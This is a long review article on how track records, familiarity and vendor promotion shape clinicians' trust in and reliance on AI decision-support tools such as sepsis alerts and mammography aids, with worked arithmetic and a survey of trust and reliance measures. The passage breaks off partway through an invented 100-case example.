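# How past success, familiarity and marketing shape clinicians' trust in AI advice

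## Clinical AI advice, and the difference between trusting it and relying on it

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a risk score, diagnosis or recommendation for a particular patient, but the clinician still makes the decision. Many of these systems now use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in data from past patients, and clinicians often cannot trace how the software produced its output. They therefore judge these systems partly by how well they have performed before, how familiar they have become, and what the maker, a regulator or their own hospital says about them.

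Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when an AI tool that has been right makes mistakes, in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong; for inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The run of correct suggestions was much shorter than months of working with a tool, errors were far more frequent than with products in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists followed wrong advice after a run of right advice, but because they all saw the same ten correct suggestions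 first, the experiment cannot show whether the run caused this.

### What appears on the screen, and how much of it a clinician can check

Some systems place a risk score in the electronic patient record. A widely used example is the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the record vendor Epic Systems sells to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Every 15 minutes, the model combines 66 features into a new score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. An alert appears once the score passes a threshold that the health system has chosen.

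Clinicians usually cannot inspect the calculation behind AI advice, though they can examine the patient. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that the structure, parameters and training procedure of a related product, the Epic Deterioration Index, were not public. Anyone can recompute the National Early Warning Score, a comparable index from the Royal College of Physicians, because the College publishes how it is calculated.

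Examining the patient can be enough to check AI advice. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case involving Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. After a sepsis alert, his charge nurse ordered rapid intravenous fluids for an elderly woman. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, reasoned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, and refused. A physician stepped in and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The woman may well have had sepsis, but Hart could check whether the treatment attached to the alert suited her.

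AI tools that read images draw a box or other mark on a scan and usually attach a number. The mammography tool that Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested in *Automation bias in action* marks regions that score at least 10 on a suspicion scale of 0 to 100. Other tools also grade the whole examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Sánchez points out that a mark is easy to check, since the radiologist only has to look at the spot. Checking the absence of a mark takes much more work, because the radiologist must read the entire image as if the tool were not there. The absence of a mark can also mislead. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers patients with earlier breast surgery or implanted biopsy clips, and includes 18 cancers found after a negative screen, of which the tool had marked the right place in three.

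Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, a language-model assistant, lets clinicians question a patient's record in ordinary language, and Scientific American quotes a physician who credited it with finding critical information buried in a cancer patient's file. A clinician can check a claim about the record by looking it up. A proposed diagnosis is harder to check, because doing so takes much the same reasoning as reaching it unaided. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez offers one possible explanation, that the difficulty of checking a diagnosis left physicians unable to tell when to accept the model's advice, but the trial did not test this. Language models also confabulate, producing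 false statements in fluent prose, and *Black Box Warning* argues that users easily overlook these because people tend to defer to automated aids.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a clinician's belief or attitude that a system will give good advice. Philosophers often require more. *Before and beyond trust* says that one party trusts another to do something when it believes that the other has the necessary knowledge and skill and also bears it goodwill. Software has no goodwill, and Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare*, note that technical systems may lack intentions altogether, so the user's view of the system's ability is a main component of trust. Goodwill can still matter when the clinician's doubt is about the company behind the product. Trust also depends on the task. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled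 Clinical Decision Support* reports that 75% of 57 surveyed clinicians somewhat or strongly trusted AI with stable ward patients, but only 44% did with critically ill patients in intensive care.

A system's trustworthiness is how good its advice is for the patients at hand, and the same product can be more trustworthy at one hospital than at another. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the Epic model at four US health systems and, for comparison, set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Of the patients it then flagged, 13% had sepsis at the University of Michigan and 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. A nurse who moved from Michigan to Oregon would trust the alerts as much as before, although each was now twice as likely to be correct. She would hardly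 notice the difference, because ten flagged patients would include one or two true cases on average at Michigan and two or three in Oregon, and chance easily hides a gap of that size. Sánchez makes the general point that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from this how a model performs across a population.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy, both overall and from case to case. Trust can therefore be too high. Asan and colleagues warn that a clinician with maximum trust would accept every recommendation, including the wrong ones.

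Reliance is the act of adopting the advice. To observe reliance, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant. The dermatologists then saw an AI rating of each image and could revise their own. The researchers had made the AI rating wrong in five of the 24 cases.

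Over-reliance means adopting wrong advice when the clinician could have judged better. In 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI rating was wrong, and in 82 of these the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice that would have improved the decision. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI rating was right, but the final answer was still wrong in 1,245. Researchers turn such counts into formal measures, but the raw counts already show that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in this group.

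Under-reliance harms patients too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes 13 cancers that the AI, acting as first reader, marked correctly but the human second reader dismissed. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries. The dismissals may have seemed more reasonable at the time than they do in hindsight. In one of the published examples, the AI had also marked a harmless spot in the other breast.

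Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It concerns how a clinician reaches a decision, whereas over-reliance concerns how the decision turns out. A doctor who sees no interaction alert while prescribing, and so skips the drug reference, shows automation bias even if the prescription is safe. Looking up the information does not always prevent it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite earlier studies in which people viewed all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

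### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Clinicians make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system failed to flag. Lyell and colleagues produced both kinds of error in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each list of medicines contained one drug that the patient should not have had.

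Without any alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. When the alert system was on but failed to flag the dangerous drug, they missed it in 78% of scenarios, more often than with no alerts at all. In those same scenarios the system wrongly flagged a safe drug, which the students withheld 64% of the time, compared with 7% without alerts. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. The students knew when they had no alerts, which probably made them more careful in those scenarios.

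Commission errors also occur in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and some of the patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

Clinicians can be misled by what an AI tool misses without being misled by what it wrongly marks. Taib and colleagues had ten readers from the British breast screening programme interpret 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with it. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. On 14 harmless cases that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 21% without the tool and 39% with it. A false mark at least gives the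 reader something to inspect and reject. The evidence is thin, because the study had only ten readers and a test set packed with the tool's mistakes, but it is a reason to count the findings that clinicians miss when the tool does, as well as the wrong suggestions they accept.

### Following without trust, and checking despite it

Clinicians' reliance on AI advice often does not match their trust in it, so a questionnaire about trust may not predict what they do at the bedside. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure that the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, she drew his blood anyway because she believed hospital rules required it and feared discipline if she wrongly overrode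 the alert. The test came back negative. The hospital replied that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that nurses should use their judgement and contact the physician.

Rules are not the only reason trust and reliance differ. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. The radiologists rated the AI-labelled advice as poorer, yet wrong advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy about equally under either label. Gaube and colleagues leave open whether the gap in ratings was too small to affect decisions or the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists really thought. Among Küper's dermatologists, self-reported trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's rating.

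Clinicians who ignore AI advice do not necessarily distrust it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model's failings.

Clinicians can also trust a tool and still check its advice. A radiologist may think highly of a detection tool and still read each mammogram before turning on its marks. Sánchez calls this pattern calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms a view first, treats the output as one piece of evidence, and looks into any disagreement.

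### Where the trust comes from, and who holds it

Asan and colleagues separate trust that grows from a user's own experience of a system from trust that comes from outside, such as the system's reputation among peers. A system's track record, meaning its past performance as the clinician has seen it or heard of it, can contribute to either kind. Familiarity requires no knowledge of results. A radiologist who works with a system's marks for two years can get used to them without ever learning from biopsies which ones were cancers, but she needs those outcomes to know its track record first-hand.

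Promotion covers what a maker, regulator or hospital says in a system's favour. It works through trust cues, meaning anything other than the advice itself that suggests competence, such as a stated accuracy, an approval, an endorsement, a brand or a citation. Promotion can overlap with past success, as when Küper and colleagues told their dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate. That figure describes the AI's record, but the dermatologists received it as a claim.

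The buyer, the clinician or both may trust an AI system. The buyer, usually a hospital executive or committee, chooses the system, often before any clinician there has used it. The clinician sees its recommendations one at a time. In 2023 UC Davis Health introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, and called it "transformational". Beebe, who worked with it, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and that nurses caught the sickest patients sooner. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

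A hospital that buys an AI system can find out things about it that a nurse on a ward cannot, by testing it on the hospital's own patients before or during use. This is called local validation. Tuttle and colleagues did this with data from three hospitals near Boston while the Epic model ran silently, producing scores that clinical teams never saw. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, they counted six false alerts for every true one when they judged each hospital stay as a whole, and 24 when they judged each prediction separately. Wong and colleagues, who cite Epic's count of 731 hospitals with the model as of August 2025, write that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without internal validation. A clinician at such a hospital who sees an alert on the screen may reasonably assume that somebody there has tested it.

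## How a track record or a promise creates trust, and when it justifies it

A clinician who assumes that her hospital has tested an alert trusts it before she has seen it work. Engineers and psychologists studied this kind of trust in pilots and plant operators long before hospitals bought machine-learning tools, because those workers also depended on machines they could not fully understand. Their theories explain how a good record or a persuasive description produces trust. Whether the clinician's trust is justified is a separate question, and answering it requires some arithmetic.

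### Grounds for trust before and after first use

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on autopilots, factories, vehicles and other automated systems. It distinguishes three grounds on which people trust a machine. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it as intended. A radiologist might trust a mammography tool because biopsies confirmed its earlier marks (performance), because she understands how it arrives at a score (process), or because its makers designed it for screening examinations like hers (purpose).

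People also infer one ground for trust from another. An operator who sees good results may conclude that the mechanism is sound, and one who has read what the designers intended may expect good results. Clinicians who cannot inspect how a tool works have to infer it from the tool's track record or the maker's description. Lee and See cite evidence that trust is fragile when it rests on only one ground. A clinician who knows only that a tool has been right so far may therefore quickly lose trust in it when it errs.

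Trust between people often starts with performance and later develops into faith. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray that found the opposite order with machines. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with high trust in that purpose, before they had any results to judge. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on the information available. A new clinical system comes with its maker's description but has no track record on the ward.

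In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) built a three-layer model of trust from experiments published between 2002 and 2013. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the task, the workload and the perceived risks, which may be why surveyed clinicians trusted AI less in intensive care than with stable ward patients. Learned trust concerns the particular system. Some of it comes from reputation and earlier knowledge before first use, and the rest develops as the person watches the system perform. Promotion can therefore have much of its effect before a clinician has seen any results of her own. So can a colleague's story of the system's success, even though it describes performance.

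Clinicians give similar reasons for trusting AI when researchers ask them. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies. In a Dutch study, obstetrics staff named validation, explainability and successful personal experience. A Swedish study of a melanoma system for general practice found that accuracy, certification and a recommendation from dermatologists mattered. The reasons clinicians report may differ from what actually changes their trust.

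### Why people stop checking

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain what happens to attention once people trust a system. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too loosely to catch its failures. It appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. Their model includes a process resembling learned carelessness. An operator skips a check and nothing bad happens, so skipping the next one feels safer. The habit strengthens until a failure becomes obvious, so it has longer to form when the system is rarely wrong.

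Lee and See describe experiments that support this account. People who monitored a highly reliable system while doing other work became worse at detecting its failures, whereas people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with rarer faults gave the same result. Few nurses or emergency doctors have monitoring as their only task.

Checking less can still be reasonable. Lee and See also report Moray's suggestion that operators may be sensibly balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of failure. A clinician who re-examined every recommendation from an excellent tool would have less time for other patients. Whether a clinician checks too little depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm a missed error does.

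### From 50 correct recommendations to the next one

Suppose a clinician has no idea how good a tool is and regards every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). If she sees *n* recommendations and learns that all were correct, the expected chance that the next one is wrong is 1/(*n* + 2). After 50 correct recommendations, it is 1/52, or about 1.9%. The true error rate could still be a good deal higher, since she can be 95% sure only that it is below about 6%.

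Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches half of the tool's errors, and a missed error is as harmful as losing 200 minutes. On average, a check then saves 100 minutes multiplied by the chance of an error, so it is worth doing only if that chance is above 2%. At 1.9%, the check takes slightly more time than it saves, so the clinician stops checking. She would reach this point after 49 correct recommendations.

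Given her evidence, there is still a 36% chance that the true error rate is above 2%. She can still reasonably stop checking if she cares only about the next patient, because the expected saving depends on the expected error rate. This holds only at these stakes. If a missed error meant losing 2,000 minutes, checking would be worthwhile above an error rate of 0.2%, and she would need 499 correct recommendations before she stopped. A record long enough to justify not checking a suggested follow-up date may be far too short for a chemotherapy dose.

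### Cases unlike those in the record

The calculation assumes that the tool is equally likely to be wrong about every patient, but real tools do better on some patients than on others. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations and is right in 98% of 900 common cases but only 68% of 100 rare ones. Assume that a check has the same cost as before and is just as likely to catch an error.

| | Common cases | Rare cases | All cases |
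|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Error rate | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Minutes spent if the clinician checks them all | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Minutes of harm avoided | 1,800 | 3,200 | 5,000 |

The tool is right 95% of the time overall, but rare cases produce almost two-thirds of its errors. A clinician whose first 50 patients are all common cases has a 36% chance of seeing no errors. If she sees none, she has learned a little about the tool's accuracy on common cases and almost nothing about its accuracy on rare ones. If she stops checking altogether, she gives up a net benefit worth 3,000 minutes per 1,000 recommendations. She could get all of that benefit by checking only the rare cases, because the benefit of checking common ones only equals the time it takes.

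Lee and See use "specificity" to describe trust that varies with the function or situation. A clinician with highly specific trust would accept the tool's advice on common cases and check it on rare ones, but she can only do that if she recognises the rare cases. Asan and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model with less than 5% of its data from dark-skinned patients. A dermatologist who knows this can be more careful with those patients. Clinicians have no such warning when a case is unusual because of an unfamiliar scanner setting or a drug that changes a laboratory value.

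### When the patients or the software change

A track record also loses value when the conditions that produced it change. Asan and colleagues distinguish locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until someone updates them, from adaptive algorithms, which change as they learn from new data. A locked algorithm's accuracy can still change if a hospital starts to admit different patients or record a measurement differently. An update can also leave the product's name and screen unchanged, so clinicians may trust the new version because they trusted the old one.

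A long record can even hide the change. For example, a clinician might have seen 500 correct recommendations when an update raises the tool's error rate to 10%. She then notices two errors in the next 20 cases. If she adds these cases to the old record, her estimate of the error rate is 3/522, or 0.6%, well below the 2% at which checking is worthwhile. If she counts only the cases since the update, her estimate is 3/22, or 14%. If errors continue at 10%, the estimate from the combined record would not pass 2% until about 113 recommendations after the update.

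People do not keep records like this in their heads, and Lee and See describe several ways trust departs from simple counting. Bad experiences weigh more than good ones, and a poor start has a lasting effect. Operators' trust falls most immediately after a fault, and the rest of the effect fades over time. In one set of experiments, an equation with this kind of delay explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on automation. A clinician may therefore react to a striking error faster than the combined record would justify, but miss a gradual decline. Experiments on repeated experience test how clinicians respond.

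### Records that confirm themselves

In the 50-case example, the clinician learned for certain whether each recommendation was correct. In practice she often learns this only if she checks. Lee and See point out that people monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. The clinician counts an error that nobody notices as a success.

Suppose the clinician checked all 50 recommendations and found nothing wrong, but her checks catch only half of the errors. The expected error rate is then about 3.8%, twice the earlier figure, and checking is still worthwhile. She would need 99 clean checks before she could reasonably stop. If she stops at 50 anyway and counts the next 50 unchecked recommendations as correct, her estimate falls to 1%, although she has learned nothing since the last check. The earlier calculation therefore left out part of the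 value of checking, since she also learns from it whether she can reasonably stop.

Clinicians discover some errors without checking for them, as when a patient returns with the disease the tool missed, but they never discover others. If a sepsis alert prompts antibiotics and the patient stays well, the treatment may have prevented sepsis, or the patient may never have had it. The clinician can easily credit the alert in either case.

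Missing alerts are even harder to learn from. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, whether or not the clinician knows how often the system misses cases. They argue that this effect grows as a system builds up a good record, and that incident reports conceal the harm. If a clinician misses a diagnosis after the system raised no alert, the report describes a clinician's oversight and may not mention the system. The paper is conceptual and does not test the idea, but the idea is consistent with the finding that the British breast-screening readers caught fewer cancers when they used a tool that had missed those cancers.

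The absence of an alert is evidence if the system is sensitive, but a poor system can also produce a long run of correct negatives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a lung nodule, and an AI tool wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. If it catches 95% of the nodules, 810 of its 815 negative results are correct, or 99%. If it catches only half, 810 of its 860 negative results are still correct, or 94%. A radiologist who remembers that negative results were nearly always correct could hardly tell the two tools apart, although the second misses ten times as many nodules.

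Clinicians may also judge a system by whether it agrees with them. In one study that Mertz and colleagues reviewed, ear, nose and throat physicians said that trustworthy AI would agree with their own clinical judgement and with expert analysis. But agreement with a clinician is a poor measure of accuracy. If a clinician is right on 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses, an AI is right on 95%, and the two err independently, they will agree in 77% of cases. A clinician who counted every disagreement as the AI's mistake would put its accuracy at 77%, even though the AI is right in more than four-fifths of the disagreements. Asan and colleagues warn that AI trained on clinicians' judgements can inherit their biases. A clinician who judges an AI by agreement can therefore also overestimate its accuracy, because it may share her mistakes.

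### A vendor's claim as testimony

Before a clinician has any record of her own, she depends on other people's testimony, and the usual question is whether the speaker knows the truth and has a reason to report it faithfully. Lee and See trace this to a 1953 account by Hovland, Janis and Kelly, who separated a speaker's expertise from any motive to lie. A vendor often knows more about its product than anyone else, but it also gains from a sale. It can mislead without lying, for example by testing a product at several hospitals and advertising the best result.

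A vendor's claim is evidence that a product is good only if the vendor would be less likely to make it about a poor one. Suppose a hospital thinks a tool is equally likely to be good or poor. If all vendors of good tools and 80% of vendors of poor tools advertise high accuracy, the advertisement raises the chance that this tool is good only from 50% to 56%. Passing an independent test that passes 90% of good tools and 10% of poor ones would raise it from 50% to 90%.

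Giving an advertisement too much weight can lead a clinician to stop checking a tool too early. In the checking example, the clinician began with no idea how accurate the tool was. Suppose a vendor claims 95% accuracy, and she treats the claim as if she had already seen the tool get 19 of 20 cases right. She will then stop checking after 31 correct recommendations instead of 49. This saves her some time if the claim was based on patients like hers, but otherwise she has stopped too early.

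A claim is good evidence only if it is precise enough for someone to prove it wrong. An accuracy figure alone is not enough, because a tool that never flags anyone is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1% of patients. The vendor should state which version it tested, on which patients and at what threshold, how common the disease was, how many cases the tool missed, and how many patients it wrongly flagged. The claim is stronger if the vendor published its plan before the test, reported results from every site, and let people with no stake in the sale do the testing. A vendor that would lose money if the figure proved false also has a reason to be careful. Even then, a test done elsewhere cannot replace local validation.

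Endorsements need the same scrutiny. Praise from ten colleagues is much stronger evidence if each has used the tool and followed up their patients than if they are all repeating the same brochure. A hospital that has paid for a system may be reluctant to admit that it works badly. Trusting a tool because a regulator approved it resembles trusting an engineer you don't know, which Lee and See say people do because of the training and regulation behind the profession. They warn that trust in a category can collapse when circumstances are abnormal. Approval for one use is also weak support for using the tool for another.

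What people hear about a system can also outweigh their own experience of it. False alarms normally slow people's responses to later warnings, but in an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, cited by Lee and See, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. Excessive promotion could backfire by leading clinicians to ignore advice that would have helped, since Lee and See report that people who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it when they discover that it is not.

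### The reliabilist defence of opaque systems

A clinician may know that a system has a good record, and have honest testimony about it, without knowing why it gives the answers it does. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that she can still be justified in trusting it. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People rely on their eyesight in this way without being able to explain how vision works.

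Durán and Jongsma call their version computational reliabilism. In it, evidence of reliability comes from four sources: formal checks that the software works as its designers specified and that its results match the facts, tests of whether its results hold up under changed conditions, its history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. They also doubt that transparency would solve the problem, because clinicians would need separate grounds for trusting a second algorithm that explains the first. Alex John London drew a parallel with aspirin in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they had good reason to, because experience and trials showed that it worked.

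One objection is that a system has no single reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman set out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). The tool in the table is 95% reliable across all recommendations but 68% reliable in rare cases, and a patient with a rare condition belongs to both groups. A defender can answer that the clinician should use the narrowest group for which good data exist. This is sensible, but narrow groups contain few patients. Even with 100 rare cases, a measured accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. There will be no useful figure for a combination of age, disease and scanner that occurs twice a year.

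Understanding the process can help here. A clinician who knows that a model depends heavily on heart rate has reason to doubt its score for a patient whose medication slows the heart, even if nobody has tested the model on such patients. Knowing how a drug works likewise helps doctors anticipate which patients it might harm. The aspirin parallel shows only that an explanation is not always necessary. A clinician has good grounds to trust a tool without one if it has passed a careful test on patients like hers.

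Another objection is that a system's reliability may not justify a clinician's trust if she has no evidence of it. Laurence BonJour, in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), imagined a man with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. BonJour thought it irrational for the man to accept the beliefs it gives him. Similarly, two nurses may see identical sepsis alerts when only one of their hospitals has validated the system. If neither nurse knows whether her hospital has done so, it seems odd to call only one of them justified in trusting the alert. Durán and Jongsma can reply that people can examine their four kinds of evidence. But a nurse on a busy ward will not examine them herself, so her justification depends on whether someone at the hospital did and whether she has reason to believe so.

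The history of successful use is the weakest of the four if nobody checked the cases, because unnoticed errors are counted as successes and can make an unreliable tool look reliable. Tests against independently established diagnoses avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight than years of apparently trouble-free use.

Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that a reliable result does not determine what the clinician should do. Even a correct sepsis alert would not have justified the fluids that the Nevada nurse refused to give.

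## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers measure trust by asking clinicians what they think of a system, and reliance by observing what they do with its advice. Neither measure shows whether patients are better off, so a study must also record whether the decisions were right. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions, but only five measured all three. If a study measures only accuracy and finds no improvement, the clinicians may have ignored good advice, followed bad advice, or done both.

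### What trust questionnaires ask

The most popular trust questionnaire is based on a study of words. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) had 120 students rate how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs, and the researchers grouped the words these people judged similar. They turned the groups into 12 statements, which they published in a journal in 2000. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers usually reverse the distrust scores and average all 12.

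The last statement on Jian and colleagues' trust scale is "I am familiar with the system". Language students in the first stage had judged familiarity unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept the word because earlier questionnaires had used it. A clinician who has worked with a tool for two years and thinks it is poor still gets a higher trust score for knowing it well. Changing that answer from 1 to 7 raises her average by half a point. If a study using this scale finds that clinicians trust familiar systems more, part of the finding comes from the scale counting familiarity as trust.

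The scale has other weaknesses. An expert review in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, notes that the developers tested words but did not report how they turned them into statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (2019), found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that clinicians trust a system, although a difference between two systems on the same scale may still reflect a difference in trust.

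Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust because ratings of how closely words relate to each were almost perfectly opposed, with correlations of about −0.95. But those ratings concern what words mean, and a nurse may find a sepsis model dependable while being suspicious of the company that sells it. Averaging her answers into a single score would give a middling result that reflects neither opinion.

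Moritz Körber's 2019 questionnaire helps show where trust comes from. Its 19 statements, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), include "The system works reliably", "I already know similar systems" and "The developers are trustworthy". A researcher who reports these answers separately can see whether an advertisement changed opinions of the product or only of its maker. Shorter scales are quicker but cannot make this distinction. Küper and colleagues, for example, gave the dermatologists in their study five general statements, including "I believe in the system".

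Self-reports also predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but self-reports explained only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. The share was even smaller among Küper's dermatologists.

### Why a high score is neither good nor bad

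A trust score measures how much a clinician trusts a tool, but whether that trust is appropriate depends on the tool. The nurse who moved from Michigan to Oregon could give the Epic sepsis model the same score at both hospitals, although it deserved more trust in Oregon. High trust can also both help and harm the same clinician. In Küper's experiment, dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to replace their own wrong ratings with its correct ones, but also more likely to abandon their own correct ratings when the AI was wrong.

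A trust score of 5.5 out of 7 also can't be compared directly with a tool's accuracy. Researchers can instead ask clinicians how many of the tool's next 100 recommendations they expect to be right, then compare the answer with the actual number. Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can match a system's capabilities, and all three can be measured using expected accuracy.

Calibration, in its narrower sense, is how closely trust matches the system's capabilities. A clinician who expects 95 correct recommendations from a tool that gives 95 is well calibrated. If she expects 99, she trusts it too much.

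Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose one tool is right 70% of the time and another 95%, but a clinician expects 82% from the first and 84% from the second. Her trust has low resolution because her expectations differ by only 2 percentage points while the tools' accuracy differs by 25. A researcher would have to ask her about both tools to detect this.

Specificity is the extent to which trust varies with the function or situation. It also covers changes over time, as when a clinician becomes more careful after a software update. A clinician who expects the tool in the earlier table to be right 95% of the time in common and rare cases alike is perfectly calibrated overall, but she trusts it slightly too little in common cases and 27 percentage points too much in rare ones.

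### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

To measure reliance, most experiments use a two-step procedure. The clinician answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. When the answers are categories such as "cancer" and "no cancer", the simplest measures are:

- Agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases with advice
- Switching rate = answers changed after seeing the advice ÷ all cases with advice

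Some researchers calculate the switching rate only from cases in which the clinician and the AI initially disagreed, which gives a much higher figure than using all cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found agreement and switching each used as a measure in eight of them. They point out that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Agreement also includes cases in which the clinician had reached the AI's answer before seeing the advice.

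For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a GP puts a patient's cancer risk at 10%, an algorithm puts it at 30%, and the GP moves to 20%, the weight of advice is 0.5. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it exaggerates small changes when the two are close. A GP who moves from 10% to 11% because the algorithm gave 11% gets the maximum score of 1.

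Researchers differ in how they score clinicians who move away from the advice. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, set negative values to 0, whereas Küper and colleagues allowed values as low as −1. The same behaviour can therefore produce different averages in different studies.

The average weight of advice may not reflect how people typically respond. The 157 GPs in Pálfi's experiment ignored the algorithm completely in 29% of responses and adopted its figure completely in 27%. Their mean weight of advice was 0.54, about halfway between those extremes, but only 12% of responses fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

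A value of 0.5 is also not a natural boundary between too little reliance and too much. Pálfi and colleagues note that averaging works best when the adviser comes from the same population as the person taking the advice. A GP should move more than halfway towards the advice of an algorithm that is much more accurate than she is, and hardly at all towards that of one that is much less accurate.

### One hundred cases

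An invented example shows what happens when a measure takes correctness into account. Suppose a clinician makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, sees the AI's answer to each, and then decides. Before she sees the advice, the cases divide as follows:

- She and the AI are both right in 63.
- Only the AI is right in 22.
- Only she is right in 7.
- Both are wrong in 8.

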